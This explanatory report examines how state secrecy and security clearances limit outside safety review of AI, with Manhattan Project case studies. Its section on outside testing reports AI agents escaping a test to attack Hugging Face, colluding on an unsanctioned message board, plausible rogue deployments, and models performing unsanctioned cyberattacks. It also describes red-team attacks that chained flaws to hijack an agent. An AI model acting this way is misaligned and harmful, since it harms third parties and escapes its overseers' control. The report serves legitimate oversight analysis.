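# Secrecy in state AI projects and outside safety review

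## Classification, clearances and outside review of AI

Governments have long kept their most dangerous technical work secret, and some now treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the same way, because a foreign spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, has the model. These secrecy rules also exclude nearly everyone who could check the system for danger. The few reviewers admitted may be allowed to see only part of the work and to share their findings with almost nobody. Outside review, the checking of an AI system by people who do not answer to those who build or run it, developed around commercial products, which were not subject to these rules.

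### How the United States keeps secrets

Presidents write most of the American rules on classification, the legal marking of government information as secret. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, set three levels according to the harm that a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only certain officials may decide to classify information, but anyone who reuses it in a new document must carry the marking over. *Secrecy's End* (2021), by the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway, argues that nearly every incentive in this system pushes people to classify more, and at higher levels. J. William Leonard, a former head of the government's oversight office for classification, told Congress in 2004 that more than half of the information that met the criteria should not be secret. His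 figure is an insider's guess and nobody has measured the share properly, but almost everyone who has examined the system agrees that too much is classified.

The 2009 order lets officials classify scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, as well as the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems related to it. A fault in a secret AI system can therefore be classified, and the person who finds it may then warn only people with the right clearance. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error or to prevent embarrassment, but the people who enforce that limit mostly work for the same executive branch that classifies the information.

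Congress set a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about their design and manufacture has been secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until the government releases it. No official has to classify it, and lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government went to court to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, held no clearance and had pieced the article together from open sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months, and the government dropped the case only after similar material appeared elsewhere. Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that contractors produce for it, so a company's unreleased model normally falls outside it. A born-secret rule for AI would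 cover company and university researchers who had never worked for the state.

A person needs a security clearance to see classified material. A clearance is a government decision, made after a background check, that officials may give that person secrets. An agency or contractor has to sponsor the applicant, and the check covers foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Official figures cited by Hathaway show that 4,243,937 people held clearances in 2019, including 1,384,060 with Top Secret clearance. Few clearance holders could test a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability).

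A clearance also gives less access than outsiders tend to assume. Under the need-to-know rule, cleared people see only what their task requires, and the people who control the information decide what that is. Compartmentalization restricts access further, because managers divide a secret program into parts whose staff may not learn about the other parts. Intelligence agencies do this with sensitive compartmented information. A handful of senior officials can also set up special access programs, with their own admission lists, when they judge the ordinary protections too weak. The defense secretary can waive the usual reports to Congress for the most closely held of these programs in the Defense Department, and then only the senior members of a few committees are told about them.

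Classified material is kept in secure rooms with guarded entry, protection against eavesdropping and no personal phones. The computers that hold it run on separate networks. An air gap is the physical separation of a network from the internet and from other networks. People testing AI behind an air gap cannot download a new tool, use outside computing power or take transcripts home, and security staff must approve whatever enters or leaves. The separation makes remote theft much harder but does little to stop people who already have access. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from military computers that had no connection to the public internet.

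Under a 1995 order by President Bill Clinton, a person who is denied a clearance or loses one can ask for written reasons, reply to them and appeal to a panel inside the agency. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts do not review the merits of these decisions. The appeal does not cover need-to-know, so a cleared scientist whom a program's managers decline to admit has no comparable recourse. Someone who lawfully holds a document can challenge its marking, first within the agency and then before an interagency panel. Members of the public can request declassification or sue for release, but judges usually defer to the government. Hathaway recounts that for years even Congress could not release a report on torture by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), because the administration refused to declassify its contents.

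Unauthorized disclosure can lead to prison. Prosecutors rely mainly on the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries a maximum of ten years per count for an ordinary leak and far more for passing secrets to a foreign power. The Act predates the classification system and covers "information relating to the national defense", a phrase whose meaning a defendant might hope to dispute. But Hathaway found that courts have accepted a classification marking as enough to meet that description, and that no court in these prosecutions has examined whether the marking was justified. She gives the example of Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who once complained publicly about a Top Secret email that wished him a merry Christmas. His complaint may technically have been a crime, though no prosecutor would bring the case. The government can also sue, or it can withdraw the person's clearance, which usually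 ends their career in this field.

### What outside reviewers do and what they need to see

Much of the outside checking of AI is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its faults. Red-teamers need a running copy of the system, and they find more when the developer switches off some of its protections for them. A third-party evaluator is an organization separate from the developer that tests a model's abilities, safety or security, by red-teaming or other methods. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, lists the main kinds of test. Evaluators check whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by helping to develop a weapon, whether it tends to deceive or sabotage, whether its safeguards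 hold under attack, and how much real help it gives a malicious person. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government bodies that do similar work.

Other forms of review rely on documents. In peer review, specialists read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They need a full account of the method and results, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiment also needs the model or the data. Developers also publish safety documents, often called system cards, on how they tested a model and what went wrong. They may revise these after scrutiny or second thoughts. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, adding, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Because readers need only the text,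 reviewing system cards is the easiest kind of review to do and also the easiest to end through classification.

Whistleblowing differs from outside review because the whistleblower is an insider, who can give reviewers evidence they did not know to ask for. To do so, the whistleblower needs someone legally allowed to hear the secret.

How much a tester can learn depends heavily on access. Hurel and colleagues use a scale with three steps:

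| Access | What the tester gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions in, answers out, with basic documentation | Basic assurance and the detection of some weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word; often the ability to train the model further; fuller documentation | Drawing out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and finding more weaknesses |
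| White-box | Weights, architecture, internal activity, training data and the developer's own findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

A black-box tester can try only a limited number of inputs, has blind spots that affect which ones they choose, and may misread why the model answered as it did. White-box access largely addresses these problems, but a person who can read the weights may be able to steal them. Each increase in access allows better testing but raises the security risk, and there is no agreement on how much access is enough. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that the phrase remains ambiguous.

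### Evidence that outsiders find what developers miss

The best-documented early case comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic let two government bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, attack their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. It could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI, working on safeguards against biological misuse, filed more than a dozen detailed reports.

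Anthropic had a similar experience. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one attack, a general method of getting past its filters, that led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than fix the single flaw. Both companies gave the testers things a real attacker would lack, such as models without the usual protections and details of how the safeguards worked. Anthropic concluded that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. OpenAI fairly cautions that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without that help.

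These are the companies' own accounts, and the companies chose what to publish. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirmed the work but pointed readers to the same two posts. No one can show that internal staff would not have found the flaws a month later. Still, the products had already been through internal testing, and the system in which CAISI found flaws was already public.

A stronger example came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke out of the exercise and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they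 were never meant to have, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Until then, the public had been under the impression that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI may already have known the scale, since its own investigation was still running, but it acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its analysis.

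The terms of that visit matter as much as the findings, because a secret program would probably impose similar ones. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact any non-public information. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, and they write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. To analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the attacking agents, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They took no payment, and OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could publish the general terms. They used that permission to tell readers that, except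 where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

METR had already tried this kind of guarded review on a larger scale. In early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The public could not have learned this from released products. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement about redactions, so reviewers can use confidential access to reach a conclusion and publish it, at least where the companies consent.

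Outside and internal tests sometimes give different results. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in simulations and with its cyber filters off. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The tests differ, and both results may well be right, but someone who read only the developer's summary would have seen only the more reassuring result.

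Outside testing has its own risks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations. The institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. A properly air-gapped test would have prevented this accident, so some measures used to protect secrets can also improve safety.

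All this evidence comes from companies that invited the testers in, and state projects are different. CAISI is independent of OpenAI, but it would be much less independent of a project run by the US government, because both would answer to the same president. Foreign testers are more independent but easier to exclude. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly could not get confirmation from either company.

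### Five questions for every case

Secret programs differ widely in technology and politics, but the same five questions apply to a bomb, a reactor, a cipher or an AI model.

1. Who could review the work, and did they answer to the people running it?
2. What could they see? A reviewer with full clearance may still get the equivalent of black-box access.
3. What did they find, and what did they miss that came out later?
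4. Who could act on the findings? A correct warning is of little use if nobody who hears it has the power to stop or change the work.
5. Did the secrets hold, and if they leaked, was it through the reviewers or through someone else?

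## How clearances and protection against spies reduce the number of reviewers

A government that wants outsiders to check a secret AI system needs people who know how to test such systems and can get permission to access them. There seems to be no published count of these people, but a rough estimate can start with the number who work on AI safety and subtract those whom each rule would exclude. The estimate below is for an American program that requires Top Secret clearance.

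### An estimate of the reviewer pool

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers worldwide were doing technical AI safety work in 2025. McAleese listed the organizations in the field and estimated each one's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, so the total is approximate. His figures for past years have tended to rise when he revised them, and one reader inferred that the current count might be 50 to 100% too low. The estimate therefore ranges from 600 to 1,200. It includes safety teams inside AI companies, who are not outsiders, and probably misses government specialists who could learn the work. Far fewer people test models for a living. McAleese counted 31 at METR, 19 at the London safety lab Apollo Research, and 50 at UK AISI.

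**Citizenship.** With narrow exceptions, only American citizens can get American security clearances. According to a federal table, NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, about 36,350 people with doctorates in computer and information sciences lived and worked in the United States in 2023. Of these, 24,700 (68%) were citizens, including 11,500 who had naturalized. Roughly 64% of the group was foreign-born, but only 32% lacked citizenship.

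That gap matters because the usual statistics on AI talent count researchers by origin. Lawfare cites an estimate that 72% of elite AI researchers earned their first degrees outside the United States, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites another that nearly half of top-tier researchers come from China. Many of these people can become citizens, though having close relatives in China may still delay or block a clearance application. They also tend to stay. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a Carnegie Endowment study that followed leading Chinese researchers at American institutions and found that the vast majority were still at one.

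Even so, 68% may be too high for a field as young as AI safety. Temporary visa holders earned 58% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025). Fewer foreigners are now arriving to start the path to citizenship. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen 89% since 2017. McAleese's count is also worldwide. The high case uses 68%, as if everyone counted lived in the United States, and the low case assumes that half do, which gives 34%.

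The exceptions for non-citizens would add few reviewers. Clinton's 1995 order on clearances lets an agency give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to a specific project when there are compelling reasons. The person may see only what the government would release to their home country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life. Contractors' employees can get this access only up to the Secret level. The government can also exclude foreigners from unclassified systems. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred them from two commercial models in June 2026.

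*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the nearest thing to evidence on whether researchers would be willing to review secret state projects. It reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They had little trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected less to other military uses, particularly logistics. A strong majority also wanted research institutions to review work before publication, so they were familiar with the idea of limits on publishing. The survey is a weak guide to what safety researchers would do in 2026, and checking a dangerous system is a different job from building a weapon.

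However, anyone who holds or has ever held a clearance must submit relevant writing to the government before publishing it. Sokolski (2023) complains in *Over-classification* that these reviews often drag on and that reviewers demand cuts even to information already public. This is a serious drawback for young academics who need to publish. The estimate assumes that between 30% and 70% of those offered a clearance would accept it.

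ClearanceJobs reports that in mid-2026 a contractor's employee waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that Top Secret-level investigations fell from 157 days to 60, but that figure covers only the investigation stage and excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter.

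Older statistics are even less reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (GAO, 2025) found that 86% of the timeliness figures in a sample of government data were inaccurate. Much of what agencies told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. In September 2026, even the government's own cyber defense agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

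GAO also puts the number of people eligible for classified information or sensitive posts at about 5.4 million in October 2022. This group is broader than clearance holders alone, and few of its members have the skills for this work. The estimate assumes that 10% of applicants who start without a clearance will be ready within three months, and 80% within a year. If a decision is three months away, the program must therefore rely on people who already hold clearances.

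Even after a reviewer is cleared, a program's managers must agree that the reviewer has a "need to know" before admitting them. Sokolski describes "billeting" limits, which fix the number of places in a program and kept out excellent technical staff only because the places were full. He adds that even the professional staff of the congressional committees that oversee special access programs rarely get into them. He gives no percentages, so the 20% and 50% used here are also assumptions.

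| Step | Low | People left | High | People left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety researchers | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | Low measured (roughly); high assumed |
| US citizens | 34% | 204 | 68% | 816 | High measured, for a similar group; low halves it by assumption |
| Willing to accept clearance and publishing limits | 30% | 61 | 70% | 571 | Assumed |
| Cleared in time | 10% | 6 | 80% | 457 | Assumed; waiting times measured |
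| Granted need-to-know | 20% | 1 | 50% | 228 | Assumed |

The result is between 1 and about 230 people, a very wide range that comes mostly from guesswork. Both ends are unlikely, because the factors would all have to be low or all have to be high. The geometric midpoint is about 17 people, fewer than the few dozen members of JASON, a group of cleared academics who advise the government. If the calculation starts instead from the 100 staff at METR, Apollo and UK AISI, even the generous assumptions leave only 19 people, and half of those 100 worked for the British government.

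Timing makes the largest difference, a factor of eight, and the government could change it most easily, by clearing reviewers before it needs them. That alone would raise the low result from 1 to about 10. Multiplying the factors probably undercounts researchers who already work with the government, because they are more likely to be citizens, willing, cleared and welcome all at once. They also have the closest ties to the state they would be checking.

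### RAND's five security levels

Protection against spies narrows access further, and can do so even where nothing is classified. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. The paper defines five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

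| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

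An attacker of the fifth kind, according to AI Frontiers, attacks the network while also recruiting employees, tampering with hardware before delivery, and studying the building's power use and radio emissions for clues about the model. In response, the project has to put staff through deep background checks and constant monitoring, and let no one handle the weights alone. The National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a similar two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. The project also has to keep the weights on isolated servers, built from parts it has inspected for hidden flaws. Visitors must pass guards and obey device bans, as they do where the government keeps classified material.

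Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would put only small groups under the strictest rules, because most of a company's employees never need to read the weights of the full frontier model. White-box testers are among the few people who do need the weights, so those rules would apply to them too. Under a two-person rule they would probably work beside an employee, who would see what they were looking for. Nevo also said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights through the connection. If the developer responds by keeping the model offline, even black-box testers, who only want to type questions into it, must travel to the site and pass the checks.

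Some defenses hinder spies much more than reviewers. RAND, for example, recommended a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to copy, while five megabytes of test transcripts would take 40 seconds. The limit would still hinder researchers who study a model's internal activity, because those recordings can run to megabytes per word, so they would have to do the analysis on site. Vetting is less selective than a data limit because it excludes a foreign expert completely, even one who could have taken out very little data.

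Progress toward the top security levels since 2024 has been partial, and none of the following steps amounts to SL5. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework matched dangerous model abilities to recommended RAND levels. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights, but it designed them for attackers less capable than a determined state. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for data centers that can resist attacks by the most capable states. RAND thought companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5, and agencies that help build the defenses may well want a say in who gets access.

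### Why a small pool might be enough

Governments can speed up clearances when they want to. About 80% of workers start their jobs on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though starting a job doesn't necessarily mean seeing classified information. The agency that runs most background checks says AI is cutting parts of the work from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But investigation is no longer the slowest stage. Even if it took no time, the average contractor would still wait 146 days for a Top Secret clearance.

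A few good people may also do most of the useful work. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, needed only three outside researchers, which suggests that 17 reviewers could examine several systems a year. Every extra reviewer is one more person who might leak. But an expert on biological weapons cannot stand in for someone who studies deception in models, and a pool this small might have only one of each, or none. If talent is so concentrated, denying clearance to one skilled reviewer also matters more, and clearance offices do not select for skill at testing AI.

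AI tools could help a small team do more work, as they did for the Hugging Face investigators. Those investigators were also free to publish their doubts about the model they had used. Reviewers working behind an air gap would have only the AI tools that security staff had approved and installed. On a new system, the most capable tool available might be the model they were testing.

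## The Manhattan Project: compartments, Oak Ridge and the first bomb test

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Some people who want the American government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at nearly all intellectual work, offer it as a model. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran the project. Its uranium plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. Many of the people best able to spot the project's dangers already worked for it, so it had plenty of expertise but almost no outside review.

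### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's exception

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how extensively he applied it. Employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers split up plant blueprints so that no single person could learn much from them, and had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Bill Wilcox, a chemist there, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)* that staff could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy", under threat of prison.

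Groves thought compartments also made people work faster by keeping them on their own jobs. Many scientists thought they slowed the work. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more use elsewhere. Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because people who each held part of the evidence about uranium-235 never put it together. Nobody can test that figure, and Szilard had fought the policy for years.

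In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes a group of young Army engineers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in the next three months. Some of the gain must have come from other changes, since Feynman had just replaced a distracted supervisor and the group had learned to run several problems at once. But the engineers devised some of those improvements themselves once they understood the work.

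Oppenheimer also won a broader exception for his laboratory. By June 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Los Alamos staff could read any document that would help them work more effectively or keep secrets better. They held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that people were discussing too much of the overall project, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information. Scientists at Los Alamos could therefore criticize one another's work quite freely, but they knew little about the plants that supplied them. Most people in the plants knew nothing about bombs.

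### The uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, from the much more common uranium-238. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of these splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface, so a sustained reaction needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass.

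That amount depends heavily on what surrounds the uranium. Neutrons leave a split nucleus fast, but slow neutrons are far more likely to split the next one. Water slows them well because its hydrogen nuclei weigh about as much as a neutron and absorb much of its speed in a collision. Uranium-235 dissolved in water can therefore go critical with a small fraction of the amount a bomb requires. Feynman first put the fraction at a tenth, then corrected it to a hundredth. The resulting burst of radiation can kill everyone standing nearby, though it would not be a nuclear explosion of the kind that destroys a city.

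The Army officers in charge at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms as Feynman remembered it. They also knew that the plant would never hold that much purified material, so they concluded that it was safe. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount of enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction.

In Feynman's telling, Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist at Los Alamos, discovered the danger at Oak Ridge by accident. The plant kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and Segrè insisted on going there to see why. The Army objected that it wanted to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually let him go. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium nitrate solution. They were still practicing with ordinary uranium, so he asked whether they would handle purified uranium the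 same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The question alarmed them, and the Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have let the information in.

Segrè (1993), in *A Mind Always in Motion*, remembers the trip differently. He writes that Oppenheimer sent him and a chemist, Richard Dodson, to find out whether uranium could build up to a dangerous amount anywhere in the process. They found several places that were "outright dangerous" and had them corrected. Segrè was under orders not to reveal secrets, but decided that it was better to stretch the rules than to have a nuclear disaster. He writes that compartmentalization had kept the local chemists from considering the danger.

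Segrè is probably the better witness to his own trip, since Feynman heard the story secondhand and was telling it to entertain an audience. Both wrote decades later, but they agree on the points relevant here: the hazard was real, the people handling the uranium did not know about it, and someone from Los Alamos had to come and look.

In Feynman's firsthand account, two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe limits, one for solutions and one for dry powder in boxes. He took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large lot of boxes in one room but had missed another lot on the other side of the wall, which does little to stop neutrons. Workers could fix these problems fairly simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes farther apart.

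Getting permission to explain any of this was harder. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff a set of rules and leave out how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules reliably without understanding them. He then said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless Oak Ridge was fully informed, a line Oppenheimer had given him to use if key technical staff were missing from the meeting. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

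After the lecture, the Oak Ridge engineers set up their own groups to do the calculations and began to redesign their plants. Feynman came back a few months later to check the new drawings, but he could not read them. Unsure whether a certain symbol meant a valve or a window, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the blueprints and told him he was right. He had found a flaw by luck, and the engineers could recognize it because they now understood the danger.

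This is the clearest case in the project's history of secrecy causing a hazard. The physics was elementary at Los Alamos, but the Army's rules kept it from the people who needed it. Segrè and Feynman were outsiders to the plant but not to the project. They worked for Oppenheimer, who answered to Groves, and Groves also ran Oak Ridge. This shared chain of command helped them get in and made their warning hard for the Army to ignore.

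Knowing the physics did not always prevent accidents. Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946, both physicists at Los Alamos, died after experiments in which they assembled material around a plutonium core by hand. Both were experts on criticality who died because of a dangerous method and a slip, so more openness about neutrons would not have saved them.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

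At a small meeting of theorists that Oppenheimer held at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that heated the next layer, and so on around the planet. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, dismissed the idea almost at once. Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, was more worried. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that Nazi slavery would be better than even a chance of ending mankind.

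Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted by the user undefined314 on the website Physics Forums, that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, another theorist at Los Alamos. The best-known written version is report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, the year after the project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert.

A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. The losses are large, because hot electrons radiate strongly and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three men chose the most dangerous plausible value wherever they were unsure. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter,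 but its lowest value was still about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. With a much larger bomb, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy, which would help to put out the fire.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also wrote that the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. The caution was sensible, but it is uncomfortable to read because the report was written after the test.

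A physicist outside the project could have checked most of this, because the calculation needed general nuclear physics and a rough idea of the bomb's energy, but no details of its design. But asking a physicist in neutral Sweden, for example, would have revealed that the Americans expected to have a bomb. The reviewers were therefore colleagues, and Teller, who had raised the question, helped to write the answer. There is no sign that this distorted the result. Bethe was a formidable skeptic, and the atmosphere has since survived explosions thousands of times larger than Trinity. Still, the whole world was exposed to the risk, and only people inside the project could decide whether the argument was good enough. Even Segrè, who knew that his colleagues had ruled it out, thought for an instant that the air was catching fire as he watched the Trinity explosion from about ten miles away.

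### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, Los Alamos scientists got a different prediction badly wrong. They underestimated the force of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, they expected the equivalent of 6 to 7 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

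For decades, the standard explanation for Bravo's unexpectedly large explosion was that the designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel. Fast neutrons can break lithium-7 apart and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and adds to the explosion. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, point out that by 1954 physicists knew enough about the lithium-7 nucleus that they should have expected this reaction. If overlooking it were the cause, Bravo would be a good argument for wider review, because an outsider who knew only what the fuel contained might have asked about it.

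The outsider might still have underestimated the reaction's size. One of the first peer-reviewed measurements, published on the day of the test, was about seven times too small, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had worked out an estimate close to the modern one, mostly from data that already existed. Nobody there had studied the question in detail until the bomb surprised them.

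But Bates and Chadwick, who both work at Los Alamos, report that the lithium explanation is false. Modern calculations show that lithium-7 reactions added little to Bravo's yield. Surprised, they asked colleagues at Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, to check, and Peter Rambo got similar results using Livermore's own computer codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. They think the real reason may never be fully understood. Few records survive of how Los Alamos explained the discrepancy at the time.

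The most likely cause of the mistake at Bravo was ignorance, perhaps made worse by haste, since hydrogen bomb design was moving very fast. Bravo is weak evidence that outsiders would have caught the mistake, because reviewers would have needed the design, the calculations and probably better data than anyone had in 1954 to find an error in the equations. Even without those secrets, they could have asked what would happen downwind if the predicted yield were too low by half, and whether the safety plans allowed for it.

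Secrecy may also have helped the wrong explanation survive for so long, because outsiders could not rerun the calculation. But insiders believed it too, and it appears in the laboratory's internal documents. Bates and Chadwick's paper does not include the calculations that overturned it, so readers have to take the correction largely on trust.

### What Moscow knew and Congress did not

Groves's investigators found no German or Japanese espionage against the project during the war. They caught people passing information to the Soviet Union from the project's laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago, but missed the more damaging spies at Los Alamos until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, gave his Soviet contacts detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, gave them data on implosion, the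 method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. According to the Department of Energy, neither knew the other was spying, and Hall's material helped to confirm what Fuchs had supplied.

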